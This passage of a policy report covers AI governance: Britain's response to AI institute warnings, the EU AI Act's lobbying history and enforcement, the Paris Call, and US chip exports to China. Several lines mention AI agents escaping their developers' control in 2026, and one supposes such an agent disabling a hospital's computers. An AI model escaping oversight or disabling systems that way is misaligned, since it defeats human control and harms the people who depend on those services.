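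The institute's own tests support the claim about cyber abilities, but ministers depend much more on the companies for the claim that AI is starting to automate AI research. Inc. Russia's summary of the letter gives two examples of the companies' evidence. Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher was supervising the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of AI work. The institute acknowledged that many of the figures were developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his warning.

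Burnham wants independent experts to check whether developers are managing the risks, and wants developers to report incidents quickly, so he is not a spokesman for the companies. He plans to seek agreement on both points in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The prime minister disagreed in public even though Britain depends on American companies and on Washington.

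It may have limited what Burnham proposed. One of his guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Two days later, the institute reported that this ability was weakening. The institute's planned standards for developers are voluntary, and the G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long, but he did not revive Labour's promised law on the most powerful models.

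He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the bill would require the hospital, but not the company that trained the agent, to report the attack.

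## The European Union: company forecasts and national champions

The European Union adopted a law on the most powerful AI models in 2024, whereas the British government promised one but did not introduce it. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the law. Companies have influenced, or tried to influence, the EU's thinking on AGI in two well-documented episodes. In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made a forecast about AI that her officials later attributed mostly to the heads of American companies. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules off the kind of model their own start-ups were building.

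### The forecast for 2026

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, predicts that the next generation of frontier models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as matching human capabilities. It gives no date. The Commission used the prediction to argue for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, when the best public centres had at most 25,000. The plan also discusses how to finance companies that would advance AI models towards AGI, so the Commission apparently wants Europe to help build it. The plan addresses AGI, although Koundouri and colleagues found no EU document that did.

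The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, about a thirtieth of the $650 billion Kyle Chan counted in four American companies' plans for 2026 alone. Still, officials were planning for models at the frontier of 2025. Running at 40% of capacity, 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

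She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and commits 90% of the money at the start, so it has little left for surprises. Her examples of surprises included AI, floods and heatwaves. She did not base any AI law or AI spending on the date.

The date was much earlier than most specialists would have given. In a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined answers of 2,778 AI researchers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Approaching human reasoning is a much lower bar, so the survey does not contradict von der Leyen, but it does suggest that her "we expect" did not summarize expert opinion.

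### Where the date came from

Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast and waited about three months for a reply. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. According to Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025), the Commission also supplied quotations.

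On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. Seventy-three scientists signed it on the first day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and its sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They wanted the Commission to check companies' claims and look for impartial evidence.

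The passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, an academic who has spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI. His presence on the Commission's list weakens the charge of marketing, but it does not make the sourcing good, because the Commission cited a remark of his rather than a study.

The Commission may not have used these sources when it wrote the speech. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL found at least one link in the reply that had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission answered that its staff use AI under human oversight. If an official used ChatGPT after Shrishak's request to find quotations defending the sentence, the four names are not evidence of what its author had read in May.

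A spokesperson also defended the forecast. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission said it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". Approaching human reasoning is different from reaching human level, but this was still a retreat from the speech, in which von der Leyen had named a year that the spokesperson no longer defended.

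In September 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, made another poorly sourced claim, that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Her source seems to have been a student's preprint that was withdrawn in May after an investigation by his university, and a spokesperson did not deny this to Science|Business. *AI labour shocks*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the president's forecast as a sign that progress has surprised senior policymakers. A reader could easily count this as a second opinion, although it may go back to the same few company heads.

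### A good forecast with bad sources

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up well, and the signatories were wrong to call it inaccurate. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor solved the British institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. Whether such models match people at most cognitive tasks depends on the definition, but von der Leyen claimed only that they would approach human reasoning, and they had done so by December 2026.

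They were right about the sourcing. Company heads have useful evidence because they see models before anyone else, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Their public forecasts also differed. In March 2024 Huang suggested that AI might pass any human test within five years, and that October Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The speech gave one date with no caveat, although officials who compared these statements would have found a range of dates and a large caveat. Relying on company heads in this way could have produced a badly wrong forecast, and the Commission has not shown that anyone there would have noticed.

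There is no evidence that any of the companies asked for the forecast to be included in the speech. The forecast supported the argument for a more flexible budget, and the Commission had the most to gain from that argument because it would have more freedom to move money. It also had good reasons for wanting flexibility that were unrelated to AI, including the war in Ukraine. Nvidia could expect to sell chips to the gigafactories, but von der Leyen had announced those in February 2025, three months before the speech.

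The more plausible influence is on what officials believe. In September 2023 von der Leyen quoted to the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, which Altman, Amodei and Bengio had all signed. She was arguing for caution at the time, so she seems to have trusted these people as experts well before she cited them to support a forecast date. This resembles the agenda-setting that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

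*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) goes further and argues that such speculation drives policy. Its best example is the AGI prediction in the Action Plan, because officials used it to justify spending. A weaker example is the nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before it made either forecast.

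### How foundation models entered the AI Act

The dispute over the AI Act began over what the law should regulate. In its first draft, in April 2021, the Commission sorted AI by use. Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. This scheme suited software with one purpose but not foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which other companies then adapt for many purposes that the developers can't know in advance.

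In May 2022, while chairing the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, France proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Cédric O was then in his last weeks as France's digital minister. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a common position that included such duties, and in June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the Parliament voted for specific rules on foundation models.

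More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, protested against the draft in an open letter that month. They wrote that it would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty", and objected that it would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of how they were used. O, who had left office a year earlier, helped to organise the letter. By then he was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring to build foundation models.

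### The paper of November 2023

By autumn the negotiators were close to a compromise that would place stricter duties on the strongest models. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper opposing it. Euractiv (2023) reported the paper's contents on 19 November, less than three weeks before the final round of talks.

The three governments opposed legal duties for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "un-tested norms", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing how a model works, its purpose and its results in tests for bias. The governments also proposed a European body to draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. They would consider penalties only if companies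 repeatedly broke the code.

The governments' main argument, according to TechInformed, was that AI's risks come from how people use it, so the act should regulate those uses rather than the technology. The same model can write a recipe or help decide who gets a mortgage, and only the second use can keep someone from buying a house. A rule on mortgage decisions covers that danger whichever model the bank uses. The governments also had reason to fear that legislators would write tests for models into law before anyone knew which tests worked.

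But a firm with ten employees might build the mortgage software on a much larger company's model. If that model treats some applicants unfairly because of its training data, the firm can't inspect the data or retrain the model. A law that covers only applications makes the firm responsible for a fault that only the developer can fix. For this reason, an association of small European technology companies opposed the paper. Such a law would also not cover an agent that escapes from its developer's own tests, and neither would Britain's plan to regulate AI at the point of use. In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the act would be a historic failure.

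The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three governments' code would cover both large and small providers. Others had suggested binding only the largest ones, which were mostly American. The governments objected that customers might trust the exempt European companies less. This position does not fit the idea that they simply wanted to protect small European companies.

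### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said a few days before the paper became public that the company wanted the act to return to its original form, a product safety law that regulated applications and not the underlying models. Cédric O had warned in October that the act could kill Mistral.

O was also well placed to make his case to the French government, which had appointed him and Mensch to its committee on generative AI in September 2023. The magazine *Capital* reported that December that he had paid about €176 for shares that were by then worth an estimated €23 million. O has rejected the accusation of a conflict of interest, but France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI while he was a minister and opposed them after he joined a company that would have to comply with them.

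Germany's counterpart to Mistral was Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg. On 6 November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included SAP, Bosch and the retail group Schwarz. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, welcomed the news and stressed how important it was for Europe to have its own AI. Two weeks later Germany joined France and Italy in asking for lighter rules.

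The argument from sovereignty was that a foreign company or government could cut off Europe's hospitals, armies and ministries if they depended on American models. Europe therefore needed companies that could build its own models. Those companies were small and would spend a larger share of their money on compliance than Google would, so binding rules meant to control powerful companies would leave Europe dependent on them.

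### What the governments got

The negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. The table compares the final law with what the three governments had asked for.

| The paper of November 2023 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rules for applications, not for models | Duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, and more for models with "systemic risk" |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance |
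| Published model cards | Technical documents for regulators and customers, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| No penalties at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only a year after the duties begin |
| The same code for large and small companies | Basic duties for all, with exceptions for many open-source models |
| A European body to draw up guidelines | The AI Office in the Commission, which can also investigate companies |

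The governments did not win their main demand, but they got a year without fines. France and Mistral, which at the time published most of its models openly, also had reason to welcome the exceptions for open-source models, although these do not apply to models with systemic risk.

The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's Order 14110. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was already at about twice the European threshold. Mistral was far below it. On the day of the agreement, it released Mixtral, which uses about 13 billion parameters for each token. To reach 10²⁵ operations, Mistral would have had to train Mixtral on about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as Meta later used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The strictest duties therefore fell on American companies first. Any threshold meant for the strongest models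 of 2023 would have had the same effect, so this does not prove favouritism.

Providers above the threshold must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law does not mention AGI, but the risks it covers include loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The law therefore deals with one of the main fears about AGI by regulating existing models.

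### How much the start-ups influenced the three governments

The timing suggests that the companies influenced the French and German positions. Both governments had accepted duties for general-purpose AI in December 2022 but opposed them eleven months later, after Mistral was founded and Aleph Alpha had raised its money. The paper also makes the same argument as Mensch's post and the executives' letter.

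But the Commission's first draft had regulated uses and not models before either campaign began. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, whose liberal party generally distrusted new rules for business, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete in the top league of AI. After the agreement, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. Italy's position is even harder to explain by lobbying, since the country had no start-up of comparable standing.

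Large American companies had also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose AI, so a lighter law would have pleased them as well as Mistral. Small firms that build on other companies' models disagreed, but the three governments did not adopt their view. This was probably because ministers already disliked rules on technology and Mistral and Aleph Alpha gave them a reason to fight over this one. The two start-ups helped to change the position of two governments but did not get the final law they wanted.

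### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, about two weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would sell Mistral's new model, Mistral Large, through its cloud service and invest €15 million. Mistral had published earlier models openly but did not do so with this one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, said the story about European champions now looked like a front for American companies.

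The sum does not support such a strong conclusion. Mistral was worth about €2 billion, so €15 million would buy less than 1% of it. A start-up also needs computing power and customers, and Microsoft could offer both. The American venture firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz had already led Mistral's two funding rounds in 2023. The timing of the talks with Microsoft would matter, because if they began before December 2023, Mistral was asking for lighter rules in the name of European independence while negotiating to sell through an American company.

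Later events are a better test of the argument from sovereignty. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest language models and turned to software that helps customers use AI. This was a year before the duties on model providers took effect, so the cost of complying with them can hardly have been the main reason. Mistral grew, and in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in a deal that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The act had not put Mistral out of business, although the Parliament's stricter draft might have cost it more.

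### The code of practice and the campaign for delay

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier the Commission had published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Companies can follow the code to show that they obey the law, or they must show it in some other way.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the text, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that they had privileged access to the drafting. The code still asks developers of the strongest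 models to assess the risk of losing control of them, which goes well beyond the model cards that the three governments had proposed.

Mistral signed a week after asking the Commission to postpone the same rules. On 3 July 2025, Mensch and more than 40 other executives, including the heads of Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year delay to the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause.

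On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, a day after France and Germany had asked for a twelve-month delay. The official reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. Members of the European Parliament gave the same reason when they backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups had already argued that industry itself was mainly responsible for the late standards.

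The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The executives had asked for a delay of 24 months and got 16 and 12. They got no concessions on general-purpose models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the regulation even widened the AI Office's powers, by letting it supervise certain systems that a company builds on its own model.

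In 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave models to voluntary codes. The result was almost the reverse. The EU began enforcing its rules on models in August 2026, when most of its rules on risky uses were still more than a year away.

### Enforcement and a new argument about sovereignty

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The office can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, justified the rules by saying that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, the three governments had said that the risk lay in applications.

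The office is small for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 of the office's 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the staff. On 29 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The office also required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

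The Commission has also continued to bring business leaders into its work. In 2026 it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. Siemens had been among the act's critics since 2023. In The Good Lobby's letter *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), campaign groups warned of a risk of conflict of interest that "cannot be mitigated". The Commission had proposed the omnibus months before it appointed Snabe, so his appointment can't explain that proposal, but he may influence later policy.

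In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its latest models, the kind of event that supporters of European champions had warned about. The Commission took it as further evidence that Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to Euronews (2026). But it added that the EU's existing laws on AI and cybersecurity would help Europe manage the risks on its own terms. Officials were now presenting the rules as part of sovereignty, which ministers had used as an argument against rules in 2023. Von der Leyen avoided a confrontation, telling G7 leaders that "the US and EU need to be strong partners in AI", as quoted in The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026).

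### The Paris Call

Macron brought governments and companies together again on 9 November 2026, at a remote meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. They were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four non-profit organisations. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clear responsibility for harm, and a system for sharing information and early warnings.

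Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives more details from the French presidency. Developers agree to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect non-sensitive results. The presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties. The Call resembles the White House Accord of September 2026 in this respect, although governments and companies signed as partners in Paris.

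In 2023, France argued that the danger lay in how people use AI. Under the Paris Call, it supports testing models before anyone uses them to see whether they can escape control. Macron was president both times, so a change of leader does not explain the shift, and the escaped agents of 2026 are a more likely cause. His method has changed less, since he again chose promises over penalties. Signing added little to Mistral's obligations because it had already accepted the code of practice and the Commission can fine it under the AI Act.

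Germany, Italy and the Commission are not on the list. Within the EU, the Call adds little to the largest developers' existing duties. It could matter more in Bahrain and Canada, where the act doesn't apply.

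## Nvidia and the export of AI chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the United States should want the whole world, including China, to depend on American chips. His opponents in both US parties see computing power, which is scarce, as the main American advantage and want China to get as little of it as possible. In 2025 Trump moved towards Huang's view and let Nvidia sell China two chips that earlier rules had blocked. The Chinese government then kept most shipments out, and in November 2026 the US government tightened its controls again.

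### What chip controls reveal about AGI

A ban on chip exports deprives China of computing power at once, but it also leaves the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers and gives them time to improve. Suppose a ban puts China three years behind in AI, but its chip industry catches up in 2032 instead of 2037. If AGI arrives in 2029 and the first country to build it keeps a lasting advantage, the ban is worthwhile. If AI changes the economy gradually, as electricity did, the United States gets a temporary lead and faces a strong competitor five years sooner. A ban therefore makes most sense to officials who think a lead of a few years could bring a lasting advantage.

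Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came close to this view in a September 2022 speech. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first controls on AI chips followed three weeks later.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, said the controls of 2022 and 2023 concerned chips "critical for military advantage". A government can want to keep fast chips away from weapons designers without expecting AGI. By December 2024 officials had a broader aim. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that month's rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. The controls are therefore reasonable evidence that Biden's officials thought a lead in AI mattered a great deal,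 but weaker evidence that they had AGI in mind.

### Biden's controls, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and by default it would refuse applications. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated about as fast but had slower connections to other chips.

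BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the agency dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. The new rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits.

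The main measure in these rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 calculates at the same speed but has more memory.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies and partners would have been exempt. Many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive countries could have expected refusal. Any buyer outside the most sensitive countries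 could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Some large data centre operators would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule went beyond denying chips to China. Officials wanted to keep most of the world's most powerful computing capacity in the United States and friendly countries, which suggests they thought its location would matter for years.

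### What Trump changed in 2025 and January 2026

Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued the rule could have pushed some countries to buy from China. The European Commission also welcomed the withdrawal. BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

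Trump at first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 his officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there, and the company wrote off $5.5 billion of stock. They reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Critics considered the deal illegal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications.

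On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the sales. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the chip as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government could collect its share there as an import duty. This route may have been a way around the ban on export taxes.

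The detailed terms came on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For exports to China, officials would now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal, if the seller met these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.
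- Total shipments of the product to China are no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples of the chips.
- The Chinese buyer screens its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The rule combined both views of the national interest. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument. But the cap on volume and the exclusion of Blackwell make sense only if the amount and quality of China's computing power matter.

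### The case for making China dependent

In Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said the United States does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also wanted America to get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. Over several years he and his supporters have made an argument with four steps:

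1. Chinese companies will develop AI whatever the United States does, because they have the engineers, the money and the customers.
2. If they use Nvidia's chips, they will write programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to another supplier will be expensive. Other countries that adopt Chinese models will have a reason to buy American chips too.
3. Sales in China pay for research that keeps Nvidia ahead.
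4. If Nvidia cannot sell there, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will take its place, improve with practice and later compete with it in other countries.

In this account, the country keeps its lead through the company's sales. Huang's main evidence was Nvidia's loss of market share in China. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that he called export control "a failure" after that share had fallen from 95% to 50%. He later said it had fallen to zero. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, held much the same view. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

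The fall in Nvidia's market share shows that Chinese companies replaced some of its chips, but not that the replacements were as good or as plentiful. A policy of denying chips to China would always reduce the seller's market share there. Huang's argument also depends on how fast AI develops, because software habits and foreign markets matter over a decade or more. If AGI arrived in two years, having sold chips to a rival would hardly help a country stop that rival from using it.

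### The case for denial

Opponents of these exports argue that Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips, partly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If so, each American chip adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one, and China cannot make enough chips on its own to train the strongest models.

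Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected this argument to AGI in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and that they might use them to build better ones and make their lead permanent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

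Members of Congress support denying China the chips for different reasons. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying there will be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", which is close to Amodei's view. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, objected to letting China's military use American technology and also wanted to rein in AI development at home. Her objection does not require believing that anyone will win a race to AGI.

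Denying China chips gives Chinese companies strong reasons to replace Nvidia, as Huang argues. Supporters of denial reply that the Chinese government was already determined to make its own chips, so American sales would help Chinese AI developers now without slowing Chinese chipmakers much. The dispute is largely about whether Beijing would relax that effort if American chips were available, a choice it had in 2025 and 2026.

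### How much computing power the chips would add

The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20 chips in 2025. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in the autumn of 2026, awaiting shipment to mainland China. It also cites a report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

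If each H200 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and is six times as fast as an H20, a thousand H200s provide one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second), and the 700,000 H20s equal about 117,000 H200s. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. The table also shows how long the chips would need, running at 40% of capacity, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110.

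| Chips | Equivalent in H200s | Addition to China's mid-2025 capacity | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 H20s | 117,000 | 15% | 25 days |
| 200,000 H200s | 200,000 | 25% | 14 days |
| 600,000 H200s | 600,000 | 76% | 5 days |

The H200 decision was therefore much more important than the H20 decision, even though it involved slightly fewer chips. The percentages are rough because China's capacity has grown since mid-2025, so the additions are a smaller share of today's total. But the official figure probably includes old and poorly used chips, so the share of useful capacity could be larger. The comparison also understates the H20's value, since the H20 has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H200 and is well suited to running finished models.

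The chips would have been divided among companies. Several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to CNA. With that many chips, one company would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Huang can also point out that the United States would still have been far ahead. CNA's report implies that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price the 600,000 chips would be worth $22.5 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue in one quarter of 2026. Most of that revenue came from newer chips, which provide more computing power per dollar. The sales would have made China much stronger, but still weaker than the United States. How much that matters depends again on whether the two countries are racing to a finish or competing indefinitely.

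### China's refusal and Nvidia's sales

Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips, although the dependence argument requires China to keep buying American chips. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over fears that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Officials then told Chinese companies to stop buying H20s, and Nvidia halted production. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. American officials were saying that they wanted China to depend on American chips, and China's leaders had no reason to help them achieve that.

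China responded to the H200 in much the same way. Days after Trump's decision, Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip, as Roy (2026) noted in January in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing let in limited numbers and wanted Chinese companies to run models on domestic chips, even though the companies badly wanted Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, the unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year.

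Both sides can use this evidence. The high prices show that American chips were scarce and valuable, as supporters of denial say. Beijing's restrictions suggest that selling the chips would not stop China from building its own industry. But Beijing may have learned from earlier American controls not to rely on Nvidia. If so, Huang was partly right about the controls' effect, and the sales came too late to reverse it.

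The new permission earned Nvidia little. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion (Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). At $37,500 each, that would be 64,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile in Hong Kong was still unsold, or the reported figure of 600,000 is too high. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why.

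Nvidia earned more from other sales to Chinese companies. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In August Nvidia described its sales to data centres in China as near zero, so this money presumably came from other products or from equipment for use abroad.

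Nvidia's future position explains its long campaign better than its present revenue does, since the company could sell most of its chips outside China. A Chinese competitor with a protected market of over a billion people might one day threaten Nvidia everywhere. With the dependence argument, Nvidia presents that threat as a danger to the whole United States.

### Huang's meetings and Trump's decisions

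Huang had unusual access to the president. The table sets his known contacts and Nvidia's lobbying beside the decisions that followed.

| Date | Contact or lobbying | US decision |
|---|---|---|
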